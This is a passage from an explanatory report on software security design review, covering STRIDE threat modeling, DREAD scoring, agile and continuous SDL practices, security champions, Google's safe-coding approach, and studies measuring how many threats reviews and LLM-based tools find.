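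Merging flows 1 and 5 is a little riskier. Both cross the trust boundary, and flow 1 carries only an email address, while flow 5 carries a token and a new password. The team has to judge the merged flow by its most sensitive contents, or it will underrate the danger of eavesdropping. Merging the web server with the mail service would be worse. It would save nine cells, six for a process and three for the flow between them, but the two programs do different jobs, and the diagram would no longer show the handover of the link.

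Teams can also merge threats after finding them. Someone who guesses a token spoofs the user and also gains privileges on the web server that the company never granted. The longer token addresses both threats, so one entry in the record is enough.

### Going interaction by interaction

The handover between the web server and the mail service matters because some threats are hard to see in either part alone. Suppose the web server builds each reset link from the website name in the incoming request. An attacker can request a reset for a victim's account and put the name of their own site in the request. The mail service then sends the victim a genuine company email with a link to the attacker's site. If the victim clicks it, the attacker gets the token. Someone looking only at the mail service might see nothing wrong, since it sends the link it receives.

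In a variant called "STRIDE per interaction", the team checks every interaction in the diagram instead. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022) defines an interaction as an origin, a destination and what passes between them. In the reset service, one interaction is "the web server gives the mail service a link to send". A larger table lists the categories to check for each type of interaction. When an outside party sends data to a process, the table includes repudiation, because someone could deny that the process received the data if it keeps no log. Without a log, the company that runs the reset service couldn't show whether a user had asked for a reset.

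Microsoft's free threat modeling software switched from elements to interactions in 2014, as Rains announced in *New Microsoft Threat Modeling Tool 2014 Now Available*. Software can instantly look up the right row in the large per-interaction table, but this is harder for people. Mbaka and Tuma quote Shostack as calling the per-interaction variant "too complex to use without a reference chart handy". The per-element table is easier to remember in a short whiteboard session, and a team using it can still ask at each arrow what the receiving component trusts without checking.

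### Ranking threats, and the end of DREAD

STRIDE sorts threats by kind but doesn't rank them, and exposure is a rough guide to priority. Hernan and colleagues recommend examining every flow, since even one that stays inside a trust boundary can fail, but spending more effort on those that outsiders can reach. The reset team would spend longer on the email to the user than on the database connection. The team could still have drawn the boundary in the wrong place, for example if the token store turns out to be on another company's computers.

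Microsoft's early teams ranked threats by DREAD, the average of five scores. Shostack says people added it because threat modeling "obviously" needed a way to manage risk. In his view, it put numbers on undefined scales and made a judgment look like a calculation. Defining the scales clearly is hard. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Microsoft DREAD Threat Classification* (2026) gives damage 5 points if "information disclosure has occurred" and 8 if someone has compromised non-sensitive user data, so a leak of non-sensitive user data could score either 5 or 8.

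Besides being inconsistent, DREAD scores could change when the vulnerability itself had not. Shostack + Friends' *The DREAD Pirates* describes a rule that a team fixes everything scoring above 6.5. Suppose the reset team scores a vulnerability 8 for damage, 8 for reproducibility, 6 for exploitability, 5 for affected users and 1 for discoverability, because nobody outside the company knows about it. The average is 5.6, so the team leaves it alone. The next day a researcher publishes the details. Discoverability rises to 10, the average rises to 7.4, and the team must urgently repair software that customers already use.

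Microsoft also had separate rules for vulnerabilities that outsiders reported, and these sometimes called for an urgent update even when the DREAD score was low. According to Shostack + Friends, repeated conflicts of this kind led Microsoft to adopt the bug bar, its table of fixed severities. The Wisconsin chapter instead names STRIDE as DREAD's successor at Microsoft, but STRIDE has no scores. It also reports that some companies and government organizations still use DREAD.

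A severity rating, from either DREAD or the bug bar, doesn't account for how hard a flaw is to fix. Shostack + Friends gives the example of Office macros, small programs inside documents, which could score a perfect 10 and still go unfixed because they are a key feature of the product. An unsafe permission setting on a storage service is so easy to fix that its score hardly matters.

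## How do companies fit design review into fast releases?

Microsoft built the SDL for very large products with long development cycles, such as Windows and Office. According to Microsoft's *SDL-Agile Requirements*, a team can reasonably be expected to meet every requirement in a two- or three-year cycle, but not in a two- or three-week one. By about 2017, Slack, which makes a workplace messaging service, was releasing new code around 100 times a day. At that rate, it could release 2,000 changes during a single four-week Final Security Review. Experts can't review every change, so companies have to choose which ones they see.

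### Doing some checks less often

Agile teams work in sprints, usually of 15 to 60 days, and may release software at the end of each one. Microsoft published a version of the SDL for these teams. Sullivan explains in Visual Studio Magazine's *Q&A* (2009) that Microsoft kept every requirement because dropping any would have made the agile version less secure. Microsoft sorted the requirements by how often a team has to meet them.

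Some security requirements apply in every sprint, including threat modeling new features, running code analysis tools and using only strong encryption in new code. Others go into three "buckets" covering verification, design review and planning, and the team does one task from each bucket per sprint. In one sprint it might fuzz the program's file handling, review the encryption design and update the bug bar. The team chooses the order but can't leave any task undone for more than six months. The remaining requirements apply once per project and have their own deadlines, such as a month to choose a security advisor and a year to move to the latest compiler.

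Threat modeling is hard to automate and can take a lot of work, so Microsoft's *Applying SDL Tasks to Sprints* limits it to what the team is adding or changing in the current sprint. A team with an existing product first needs a baseline model that covers at least the places where strangers can connect, the ways into highly privileged processes, and any stores of sensitive data.

Every sprint ends with a short version of the Final Security Review. The security advisor checks that the team has met the every-sprint requirements, done a task from each bucket, kept to its deadlines and left no bugs open above the bug bar. Failing any of these checks blocks the release unless the team has an exception. The team also fails if more than 20 percent of its members haven't taken a security course in the past year.

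Longer exceptions may need approval from more senior people. A manager normally approves an exception to a requirement of Moderate severity. If the team needs only two weeks, the advisor may lower the severity so that the team's own security champion can approve the exception. If the team needs the full six months, the advisor may raise the severity so that senior management has to approve it. This seems sensible because a longer exception exposes customers for longer.

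The buckets let some problems through. A team with two-week sprints has 13 in six months, so it could release 12 versions before first fuzzing its file handling. In *Appendix T* (2012), Microsoft admits that a team can release a product without ever completing some requirements. The company accepted this, and didn't require a sprint devoted entirely to security, so that security work wouldn't slow new features too much. Teams that model only the changes can also miss threats that arise from how new and old parts interact.

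### Deciding which projects need an expert

Slack tied security review to new features because it had no long sprints that could end with a review. Its security team built a web tool called goSDL, which a developer or product manager opens by typing a command in Slack. According to SecurityWeek's *Slack Releases Open Source Secure Development Lifecycle Tool*, the first questions include whether the developer thinks the security team should be involved and whether the code adds login features or changes existing security controls. The answers produce a risk rating, which helps determine how closely the security team gets involved.

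The developer then selects the components the feature uses, such as a programming language or a web application, and goSDL generates a checklist for those components only. Slack's *Moving Fast and Securing Things* explains that the tool opens one ticket with the developers' checklist and another that gives the security team the design documents, the developers' names and a link to the code. Once the developers have ticked most of the items, the security team asks about the rest.

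Slack made the checklist a launch requirement, so leaving it unfinished can presumably delay a feature, though the company wanted to avoid blocking developers. Slack reports that outside researchers submitted a fairly constant number of valid bugs per month while the number of new features grew, but acknowledges that other factors were involved. SecurityWeek describes the tool as meant for the middle or end of a project, which is late for finding design flaws. Slack published the code for other companies to use but archived it in November 2025, according to the page for Slack's *goSDL*.

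In the *Security Review Framework*, a draft process that the software company GitLab is still trying out, a product team first answers 12 yes-or-no questions about a feature, such as whether it handles customers' credentials. If every answer is no, the team gets guidelines to follow on its own. Otherwise, the team scores the feature on several scales, and a total of 12 or more sends it to security engineers. A wrong answer can therefore keep a risky feature away from the experts. The engineers aim to finish each stage of a high-risk review in five days and each stage of a critical one in ten.

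Suppose a team extends an existing feature to let any logged-in user import files from another company's service. The feature scores 3 for processing untrusted data, 4 for being open to all logged-in users, 3 for connecting to a service outside the trust boundary, 2 for building on an existing feature and 0 for a quiet launch, for a total of 12. If the team mistakenly treats the other company's service as part of its own system, the third score drops to 2 and the total to 11. At that score, the team completes a checklist and runs automated scans itself, and no security engineer reviews the design.

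The people who fill in such a form know the design best but may know little about security. A company could have an expert check a random sample of the low-scoring projects to find out how often their answers are wrong.

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, uses a meeting instead of a form. In Mozilla's *Rapid Risk Assessment*, a trained risk analyst meets one or two people who know a service, ideally while they are still designing it. The meeting should take about 30 minutes:

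1. Record the service's name and its owner, meaning whoever would decide to switch it off in an emergency (1 minute).
2. Have the owner explain what the service does, and restate it until the owner agrees (5 minutes).
3. List every kind of data the service stores or handles, and how confidential each one is (5 to 10 minutes).
4. Ask what would happen if all the data became public, if it were wrong, or if the service disappeared, and rate the damage (5 to 10 minutes).
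5. Write down recommendations and how much each would help (5 minutes).

The analyst rates damage to reputation and productivity on fixed scales and adds financial losses where the group can estimate them.

| Impact | Public reaction | Time a small team loses | Time a large team or the whole company loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Not much | Under 24 hours | Under 2 hours |
| Medium | Emails, bug reports and social media messages | Under 2 days | Under 24 hours |
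| High | Technical news | Under a week | Under 2 days |
| Maximum | Mainstream news | Longer | Longer |

If any impact is High or Maximum, the analyst proposes a fuller threat model and a penetration test. The group spends little time on how likely an attack is or how well existing protections work because, according to Mozilla, likelihood is very hard to judge and people easily get lost in "what if" questions. The analyst steps in when a discussion of how to fix something lasts more than a minute, and Mozilla counts a first meeting of over an hour as a failure.

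Because the rating leaves out likelihood, a well-protected service and a badly protected one can get the same rating. The rating mainly determines which services get a closer look, which makes this less of a problem. An owner's misunderstandings are also more likely to come to light when an analyst has to restate how the service works than when the owner only fills in a form.

The meeting produces recommendations, and the service's owner decides what to do about them. The meeting doesn't itself block a release, although under Mozilla's *Standard levels* the company rarely accepts a maximum risk. Mozilla assesses whole services rather than single features, so if a team adds a new kind of data to a service with a low rating, the rating will be out of date until someone thinks to revise it.

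### Training security champions

At Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, a security engineer from outside the product team has to review every new service or feature before launch. AWS wrote in 2023 that its product teams always grew faster than its security teams, however many experts it hired, and that reviews were becoming a bottleneck. It trained product-team volunteers, whom it calls Security Guardians, to do part of the work.

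A Guardian helps the team start its threat model during design and follows up on the mitigations. Before the team submits its work for review, the Guardian checks the design documents, the threat model, the results of automated scans and whether the product is ready for penetration testing. The security engineer then does the final review and works with the Guardian to make sure the team resolves any findings. The Guardian's approval alone isn't enough for a launch. AWS says reviews are faster and turn up fewer serious problems when a Guardian takes part.

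According to AWS's *How to build a Security Guardians program to distribute security ownership*, Guardians spend an average of 3.5 hours a month on the role, and each security review takes about four hours of effort. Most Guardians are developers who already have a full-time job, and AWS warns that the effort of finding and training them is largely wasted if they lose interest. AWS offers them training, awards and colored belts, and sends senior leaders a quarterly newsletter about their work.

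Other companies have found it hard to support their champions. Gutfleisch, Schöps and colleagues (2023), in *Security Champions Without Support*, followed five development teams at a large e-commerce company that had appointed champions, and interviewed 15 people. The champions varied in knowledge and commitment, and the teams adopted widely different security practices. But the champions agreed that they got too little support from the company's security experts and managers. *Facilitating Security Champions in software projects*, based on a survey of 73 champions and 11 interviews at a Norwegian software company, also reports problems with training and communication.

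An overloaded champion may approve a threat model after a quick glance, and the record will look the same as if the check had been careful. The UK Health Security Agency tries to detect this in its own teams. Its *Security champions* (2025) gives a team an amber rating instead of a green one if the champion is "named but not actively involved". At AWS, the security engineer can still catch what the champion missed. A company that lets champions give final approval saves more expert time but loses that second review.

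### Making the mistake impossible

Christoph Kern, a security engineer at Google, argues that companies should stop relying on people to notice many common vulnerabilities. His usual example is SQL injection. Many programs send commands to a database in a language called SQL. If a program builds a command by joining its own text to whatever a visitor typed into a form, the visitor can type a piece of SQL and the database will run it. Programmers know not to build commands this way, but in a large program they have to avoid it in hundreds of places, and eventually someone makes a mistake.

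Kern doesn't think reviewers can make up for this. In *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety* (2024), he points out that an expert's assessment applies only to the version the expert read, and that nobody can fully understand a program of many hundreds of thousands of lines. In *Safe Coding* (2025), he describes an alternative in which experts identify a risky operation, such as sending a command to the database, and wrap it in a module that is safe however other programmers use it. At Google, the database module accepts only a special type of text, which programmers can build only from trusted pieces, such as text written in the program itself. Visitors' input goes separately to the database, which treats it purely as data.

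An automated check then blocks direct use of the risky operation everywhere else and points the programmer to the safe module. A programmer who needs the risky operation has to ask the experts to review the new code and add it to a list of exceptions. Review therefore starts only when someone wants to do something dangerous, and the code can't go in until the experts agree. This works only if the safe modules handle nearly everything programmers do, so that they almost never need an exception.

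Kern reports that hundreds of Google applications using the safe database modules have had no reported SQL injection vulnerabilities for more than a decade. Cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's code runs in another visitor's browser, used to cause tens of vulnerabilities a year in a single large application such as Gmail. Hundreds of applications built on Google's newer web frameworks now average less than one report a year combined. These are Google's own figures and cover only reported vulnerabilities, but a drop of that size is hard to explain by chance or less careful searching. A small security team maintains the modules for thousands of developers.

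The same approach can prevent some design flaws. Most web applications need to encrypt their traffic and check who is making each request, so Google builds those decisions into its frameworks instead of leaving them to each team. Kern accepts that other threats are specific to an application, since a banking app is very different from a photo editor. Google also exempts some old components that nobody has converted yet. The modules protect against honest mistakes, but a malicious programmer could bypass them by rebuilding a visitor's text one character at a time out of trusted letters.

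A secure default also can't prevent a kind of flaw nobody has thought of. A safe database module, for example, wouldn't stop the password-reset service from emailing a victim a link to an attacker's site. Someone would have to find that problem in a review first. The experts could then write a module that builds links safely, which would reduce the need for later reviews of the same problem.

### Checking continuously

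By 2024, some of Microsoft's own services shipped daily or several times a day. That March, the company described its "continuous SDL", in which tools such as CodeQL, which searches source code for security problems, send their results to a central "compliance engine". The engine determines whether a product meets each requirement, triggers action if it doesn't, and stores the data behind each decision for later checking. In pilot projects with CodeQL, teams dealt with 92 percent of the resulting tasks on time. This suggests that developers acted on the reports, but the figure doesn't measure how many problems CodeQL missed.

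Microsoft also revises the SDL's requirements. In 2023 it added six, retired six and made major updates to 19. Microsoft (2026) reports that it has since extended the SDL to security problems specific to AI.

Microsoft concedes that it may never fully automate some requirements. A program can confirm that a threat model exists and was updated last week, but judging whether the team thought of the right threats is much harder to automate. Microsoft more recently advises keeping human review for the most critical scenarios and assets. It also recommends a complete and regularly updated inventory of everything the company is developing, because automation can't check a project that isn't on the list. The remaining risk is that someone wrongly classes a project as non-critical, which can also happen with a questionnaire.

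AI models could take over more of the search for vulnerabilities. In April 2026, Microsoft announced in *AI-powered defense for an AI-accelerated threat landscape* that it planned to build models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview into the SDL to find vulnerabilities and develop fixes. It expected to find more problems, faster and earlier in development. It also warned that a large volume of findings can overwhelm developers unless the findings are ranked by how easily an attacker could exploit them and how much harm that would cause.

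The sorting itself may have to change. Microsoft says that models can now combine several less serious vulnerabilities into one working attack. The bug bar rates each bug separately and, as Sullivan describes it, let teams ship with bugs rated Low. A product could pass with three Low bugs that together let an attacker in, so reviewers would need to consider bugs in combination.

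## How many of the real threats does an analysis find?

All of these processes rely on reviewers to notice most of what is wrong with a design. Researchers test how well people do this by giving several teams the same design and comparing each team's list of threats with a list that experts have checked. They usually report precision, the share of reported threats that are correct, and recall, the share of real threats that the team reported. If a system has 20 real threats and a team reports 10, of which 8 are real, the team's precision is 80 percent and its recall is 40 percent. Low precision means that time is wasted on false alarms, and low recall means that threats nobody knows about remain in the product.

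### Ten student teams and a newspaper

Scandariato and colleagues were the first to measure both figures for STRIDE. Over two years, 41 computer science master's students in ten teams analyzed a system for a newspaper publisher to produce digital editions, deliver them to subscribers and sell advertising. They had about 50 pages of documentation and seven and a half hours of lectures, more training than most people doing threat modeling at Microsoft had received. They started in a four-hour lab and had about ten days to finish. Three teams analyzed the whole system, and the others picked a part of it, such as the journalists' and managers' side.

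The average team spent 25 person-hours and reported 26 threats. Of these, 21 were correct, but the team missed another 39. Precision averaged 81 percent and recall 36 percent. The students found 1.8 correct threats an hour excluding the time spent writing threats up, and 0.9 an hour including it.

The teams' results varied widely. One team found 53 threats and missed two, while another found eight and missed 52. The best team raised the mean recall considerably. The median team's recall was about 26 percent, and the mean would be 29 percent without the best team. That team had the smallest diagram, with seven elements, which may have helped it be thorough. But four other teams all had ten-element diagrams and still found anywhere from eight to 38 threats. The best team also reported the most false alarms, 15.

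Teams that spent more hours did not find more correct threats. Teams that rated the search for threats as harder tended to find more, perhaps because they understood how much there was to look for. The researchers had the impression that most students did not realize how much they had missed, and discussing the results at the final exams confirmed this. A team's confidence in its own analysis is therefore weak evidence that the analysis is complete.

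Denial of service had the most misses, almost three for every correct threat. The researchers looked for particular threats that teams kept missing in this category and in information disclosure, but found none. They suspect the students were overwhelmed, since Microsoft's threat trees have 20 entries for denial of service alone. For repudiation, teams reported about as many incorrect threats as correct ones. Some of the incorrect ones were too vague to assess, and others concerned weaknesses in the system's logs, although according to the assignment it kept none.

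In a third year, 16 students in four teams analyzed a version of the system with login and access controls. Their diagrams averaged 47 elements instead of 14, and they spent 74 hours on average. Precision was 76 percent and recall 31 percent. Four teams are too few to show that the extra controls made the work harder, but the low recall of the first two years was evidently not specific to a system without any security.

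### How the experts set the yardstick

Calculating recall requires knowing how many real threats there are, so two of the researchers, both security experts, went through Microsoft's threat trees and decided which entries applied to the newspaper system, given assumptions such as unencrypted connections. They marked the reports separately, disagreed on fewer than 4 percent of the 260 threats, and settled those cases by discussion. They counted a reported threat as correct if it matched an entry in the trees, applied under the assumptions and described a realistic attack. They counted an applicable entry as missed if the team's report contained no example of it.

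This count is lenient because a team that described eavesdropping on one data flow got credit for eavesdropping in general, even if it never considered the most sensitive flow. If the experts had required every threat to every element, each team would have had to list an average of 214 threats. At the students' speed, one person would have needed up to 26 working days to list every threat for the largest diagram.

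The 36 percent is thus the share found of the kinds of threat in Microsoft's catalog that applied to this system. A threat that isn't in the catalog can't count as missed, so the share found of everything that could go wrong may well be lower. The count also gives every entry the same weight, so a team that found all the serious threats but skipped the trivial ones would have scored badly.

Students are reasonable stand-ins for developers who are building their first threat model after a short course. Scandariato and colleagues cite research in which students performed about as well as professionals on some other software tasks, such as selecting requirements. But the students who analyzed the newspaper system knew it only from documents, whereas a product team has usually worked on its system for months. Experienced analysts may also do better. In a New York field study of a different method,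 25 practitioners produced very accurate results. The student figures are a rough guide to what beginners achieve, and the gap between 13 and 96 percent suggests that the team matters at least as much as the method.

An analysis that misses two-thirds of the threats can apparently still improve a design, a benefit that recall doesn't measure. The third-year students wrote security requirements for login and access both before and after their STRIDE analysis. Beforehand, all four teams assumed that some kind of login existed, although the assignment asked them to deal with it. Afterwards they called for passwords that are hard to guess, encrypted transmission and sessions that expire, and they considered how customers could tell the real site from a scam. However, there was no comparison group, and a second attempt at any task tends to be better.

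### Two variants of STRIDE, and less time

In *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared*, Tuma and Scandariato (2018) had 110 students, in teams of up to five, test whether it is better to analyze a diagram element by element or interaction by interaction. Mbaka and Tuma later repeated the experiment with 45 master's students, nearly all in pairs, who analyzed a remote home-monitoring system.

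| Average per team | Tuma and Scandariato, by element | Tuma and Scandariato, by interaction | Mbaka and Tuma, by element | Mbaka and Tuma, by interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 3.5 hours | 3.95 hours | 2.3 hours | 1.9 hours |
| Correct threats | 14.3 | 11.6 | 5.3 | 5.9 |
| Wrong threats | 14.2 | 15 | 11.3 | 9.5 |
| Precision | 62% | 58% | 40% | 43% |
| Correct threats per hour | 4.35 | 3.27 | 2.5 | 3.57 |

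The precision figures are averages of each team's percentage, so they don't exactly match what the rows above would give. Neither experiment found a statistically significant difference in precision or speed between the variants, and each variant was slightly ahead in one of the experiments. Recall differed significantly in the original experiment, but Mbaka and Tuma did not measure it. Their results give little support to the idea that only experts should analyze a system interaction by interaction. The students who worked that way also liked their method more, while most of the element-by-element teams said they disliked theirs.

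Precision was far lower in the replication than among the newspaper teams, partly because Mbaka and Tuma counted a threat as wrong if the students left out its description or assumptions. One pair listed 70 threats, of which only seven were correct. The students also trained from videos, worked for about two hours and got credit just for taking part. The experiments differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of time, but a short session by two beginners can produce more false alarms than real threats.

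The speed per person is more consistent. The times in the table are for whole teams. Divided by team size, the rates are between 1.2 and 1.8 correct threats an hour for each member of a pair, and roughly one for each member of the larger teams. The newspaper teams, which recorded person-hours, fall in the same range.

### Starting from what matters most

Missing two-thirds of the threats may not matter much to a company if the missed ones are minor. *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, by Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, therefore looked at how serious the threats were. The study took place at two automotive companies. At each, one team used standard STRIDE and another used a "risk-first" version called eSTRIDE on the same system. One company is a large maker of trucks and buses, where most participants had security training. The other develops and tests self-driving technology, and its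 participants were security novices. Some of the researchers worked at Volvo and the German firm Zukunft Mobility.

A risk-first team first lists what the system has to protect and rates how much it matters if someone reads, alters or blocks each item. It then follows only the high-priority items through the diagram and skips the threat categories that don't affect them. The truck maker's system let drivers install new truck software through a phone app. It matters a great deal if someone alters that software and very little if someone reads it, so the team can follow it from the company's server to the truck, looking for tampering and ignoring eavesdropping.

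| | Trucks, STRIDE | Trucks, risk-first | Self-driving, STRIDE | Self-driving, risk-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct threats | 12 | 13 | 40 | 32 |
| High-priority threats | 4 | 8 | 6 | 15 |
| Total time | 3 h 50 min | 5 h 10 min | 7 h | 5 h 45 min |

The risk-first teams found at least twice as many high-priority threats as the other teams, and about the same number of correct threats per hour. They didn't find the high-priority threats any sooner, partly because they spent 1 to 2.5 hours on ratings before they began the main search.

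At both companies, the team using STRIDE, the standard method, missed at least half of the high-priority threats on the two teams' combined lists. The lists for the truck system contained eight such threats, of which the risk-first team found all eight and the STRIDE team found four. The lists for the self-driving company's system contained 17, of which the risk-first team found 15 and the STRIDE team found six. These shares are probably higher than the true recall because they don't count serious threats that both teams missed.

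Each company had only one team per method, so differences between the people could explain part of the result. The truck maker's risk-first team also had an extra member, a trainee. Some of the researchers had invented the risk-first method, and the researchers assigned the final priorities, though they checked unclear cases with the companies' staff. But the gap was large at both companies, and the explanation is straightforward, since people who look mainly at the most valuable parts of a system find more of the threats to those parts. The risk-first truck team missed six threats that the other team found, all of medium or low priority.

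The novices found about twice as many correct threats per hour as the trained participants. They argued less about whether an attack was feasible, which slowed the trained teams but also helped them find serious threats. A smaller share of the novices' threats were high-priority, whichever method they used. They also ranked threats poorly. The STRIDE team at the self-driving company agreed with the researchers on the priority of only 32 percent of its threats, and rated about half too high. The trained STRIDE team agreed with the researchers on 73 percent. Most of its errors were high-priority threats rated as medium, which is the more dangerous mistake if a company fixes only the threats rated high.

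### What automated tools find

In *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) tested two threat modeling tools on applications that programmers had deliberately filled with vulnerabilities for security training, so they didn't need an expert's list of threats. The applications were a cloud service with seven vulnerabilities and a banking application with 63. Each tool received a diagram and a description of each application. Microsoft's free threat modeling tool applies fixed rules to a diagram. The researchers' own tool, ThreMoLIA, sends the material to a language model, in this case OpenAI's GPT-5. For each vulnerability, an expert then checked whether at least one reported threat described it or the condition that made it exploitable.

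In its best configuration, ThreMoLIA covered 65 of the 70 vulnerabilities, while Microsoft's tool covered 39. Microsoft's tool missed all ten vulnerabilities in the bank's AI customer support, a type of feature outside the tool's traditional strengths. That explains only part of the difference, because ThreMoLIA also covered more of the bank's other 53 vulnerabilities, 48 compared with 35. Extra project documents also helped ThreMoLIA, which covered 46 of the bank's 63 vulnerabilities from the data flow diagram alone and up to 54 in a single configuration with the documents.

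Adamov and colleagues did not count false alarms, arguing that a threat can be valid even if these applications don't have the matching vulnerability. That is fair, but a tool that listed every attack in a textbook would get a perfect score on this test. Both applications are also public, so GPT-5 may have seen descriptions of their vulnerabilities during training. The researchers changed the applications' names to reduce this risk.

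Language models did less well in a comparison with people. Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues (2025), in *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools*, collected 56 threat models that six tools based on language models produced for two systems with biometric login, such as face recognition. They compared these with four sets of threats from human analysts, both novices and experts. The tools' threats somewhat resembled the human ones, but the tools performed poorly overall, especially on expert-level threats. The choice of prompt mattered about as much as the choice of model.

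The two results are compatible. Training applications contain well-known vulnerabilities for students to practice on, and these appear many times in a language model's training data. An expert adds threats that depend on the details of one system. The measures also differ. Mollaeefar and colleagues scored agreement with people, so a tool would presumably get no credit for a real threat that no analyst had listed. Stronger models have appeared since both experiments, so the scores probably don't reflect what the best current tools can do.

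Sorting threats into categories is a separate skill from finding them, and sorting mistakes do little harm in a review. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) tested eight language models in 52 configurations on sorting threats in 5G phone networks into the six STRIDE categories. Larger models generally did better, but not consistently, and not well enough to be reliable.

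A threat description can also be correct but unhelpful. Verreydt, Van Landuyt and colleagues give examples in *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions*, from tools that analyzed a face recognition system. STRIDE-GPT listed "log all successful and failed authentication attempts" as a threat, although it is a defense. ChatGPT warned of attackers who guess repeatedly and recommended limiting the number of attempts, which would suit almost any login page. Precision and recall don't measure whether a description identifies the flaw in the particular design, explains why it matters and proposes a remedy, as Verreydt and colleagues suggest a useful one does.

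### Checking threats with a diagram or a language model

If tools produce long lists, people have to decide which entries are real. Mbaka and Tuma (2024), in *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models*, ran a pilot experiment on this task with 41 master's students. Each student judged ten real threats and ten bogus ones, spread over two common programming tasks. In one bogus threat, a stranger without any privileges submitted code to a GitHub project, which the project's owner can set rules to block. Some students had a data flow diagram, some could ask GPT-3.5 Turbo for advice, some had both, and some had neither.

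| Help available | Real threats accepted (of 10) | Bogus threats accepted (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 3.1 |
| Diagram | 6.0 | 3.5 |
| Language model | 9.4 | 4.7 |
| Diagram and language model | 8.1 | 7.4 |

Students with the language model accepted more threats, both real and bogus. Those who had both the model and the diagram could barely tell the two kinds apart, accepting on average 8.1 real threats and 7.4 bogus ones. All the students with access to the model took its first answer, and most knew little about security. The diagram made no clear difference. The exact numbers mean little because each group had only around ten students and the model was already old by 2024. A current model would likely give better advice. Accepting the first answer is a problem with any model that is sometimes wrong, because the person adds no independent check.

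### What a second review adds

An obvious remedy for low recall is to have somebody else do the analysis again. If each review finds a share *r* of the threats, and the reviews are independent, then each one misses 1 − *r* of whatever the others missed. After *n* reviews, the share found is

1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ.

At the newspaper teams' average of 36 percent, one review misses 64 percent of the threats. Two reviews miss 0.64 × 0.64, or 41 percent, so together they find 59 percent. Three find 74 percent. Passing 90 percent would take six reviews, or about 150 person-hours if each took as long as the students' did. At the median team's 26 percent, two reviews find 45 percent and three find 59 percent.

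Real reviews aren't independent, because some threats are harder to see than others and people with the same training tend to miss the same ones. Suppose half the threats in a system are easy to find and half are hard, and each review has a 62 percent chance of finding any given easy threat and a 10 percent chance of finding any given hard one. One review still finds 36 percent of the threats on average. But two reviews find 52 percent, compared with 59 percent if they were independent, and three find 61 percent, compared with 74. By then the reviews have found nearly all the easy threats, so further reviews mostly find the same ones again.

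For the bank application, for example, Adamov and colleagues combined the results of two ThreMoLIA configurations that covered 54 and 52 of the 63 vulnerabilities. The second configuration added four vulnerabilities to the first one's 54, leaving five unfound. If their misses had been independent, it would have added about seven. Both configurations used the same model, and a tool combined with a person might share fewer blind spots.

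The automotive teams' findings overlapped less. At the truck maker, the two teams found 12 and 13 correct threats, with six in common, for a total of 19. At the self-driving company, the teams' lists of 40 and 32 threats had 14 in common, for a total of 58. A second team using a different method therefore added many threats, even after a careful first analysis.

The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many threats both teams missed. The truck maker's risk-first team found six of the STRIDE team's 12 threats. If it also found half of all the threats in the system, its 13 threats imply a total of about 26, seven of which are on neither list. The same calculation for the self-driving company gives a total of about 91, with 33 on neither list. Biologists estimate animal populations in much the same way, by checking how many animals in a second catch they had already marked in the first.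 The estimate is too low if both teams tend to miss the same threats, and too high if their methods steer them toward different ones. The truck figure is little more than a guess because the lists share only six threats, but a single review would give no estimate.

### What a gate can rest on

A gate can reasonably require a decision on every threat an analysis reports. When teams had enough time, about four in five of the threats they reported were real, so most of those decisions will be worth making. In a rushed session, more than half of the reported threats may be wrong. A product team therefore needs an easy way to dismiss a false alarm with a written reason. Preferably, somebody else would check that reason, as Microsoft's reviewers did with dismissed bugs.

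A clean analysis doesn't prove that a design is safe. Suppose 20 of a company's 100 projects each contain one serious threat, and a review has a 36 percent chance of finding it. The reviewers would catch about seven and, if they raised no false alarms, pass the other 93 projects. Thirteen of those 93 would still contain a serious threat, so passing the review lowers a project's chance of containing one from 20 percent to 14 percent. A risk-first review should do better on serious threats, but the evidence for how much better comes from only four teams.

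Hours spent and the number of threats listed are also poor conditions for passing. The students' hours did not predict how many threats they found, and anyone can lengthen a list with a language model. Better conditions are that the team has considered the most valuable parts of the system and that someone with security training has reviewed its priorities. The second matters because the novices' ratings were so unreliable.

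A company that can't accept a certain harm needs protection that works even if nobody foresaw the attack. A cash machine's daily withdrawal limit, for example, works whether the thief guessed the PIN, filmed it or used a method that no reviewer thought of.

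## Do organizations that use these reviews end up more secure?

Organizations that use these reviews probably do end up more secure, but nobody has measured how much of the improvement comes from the reviews. The favorable evidence from working organizations is mainly Microsoft's before-and-after counts, a study of New York City's network defenders, and Amazon's figures about its own program. None of it has a proper comparison group. The main counterexample is a serious break-in at Microsoft in 2023, after the company had required security reviews for almost twenty years.

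### Microsoft's bulletin counts

Microsoft publishes a security bulletin when it fixes vulnerabilities in a released product. Lipner and Howard compared two server operating systems by counting the Critical and Important bulletins issued in the year after each release. Microsoft built Windows 2000 before the security pushes and Windows Server 2003 with most of the steps that became the SDL. eWeek gives the totals as 62 bulletins for Windows 2000 and 24 for Windows Server 2003, a drop of 61 percent.

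Lipner and Howard made a similar comparison for the SQL Server 2000 database and the Exchange 2000 mail server. Both product teams held security pushes before releasing a service pack, a collection of fixes for an existing product. Lipner and Howard counted bulletins over equal periods before and after the service pack, 24 months for SQL Server and 18 for Exchange, and again reported a significant improvement. The web server in Windows Server 2003 had only one bulletin in two years, for a component that isn't installed by default.

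The same paper calls it "premature for Microsoft to make conclusive claims" that the SDL improves security, because the samples were small and covered short periods. Its conclusion, a few pages later, is less careful and says that Microsoft's experience indicates the SDL is effective.

### Other explanations for the drop

Microsoft was already issuing bulletins less often. The totals for all its products come from Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Issues 3 Patches, 1 Fixes Critical SQL Flaw* (2002) for the first two years and from eWeek for the rest.

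| Year | Bulletins for all Microsoft products |
|---|---|
| 2000 | 100 |
| 2001 | 60 |
| 2002 | 72 |
| 2003 | 51 |
| 2004 | 45 |

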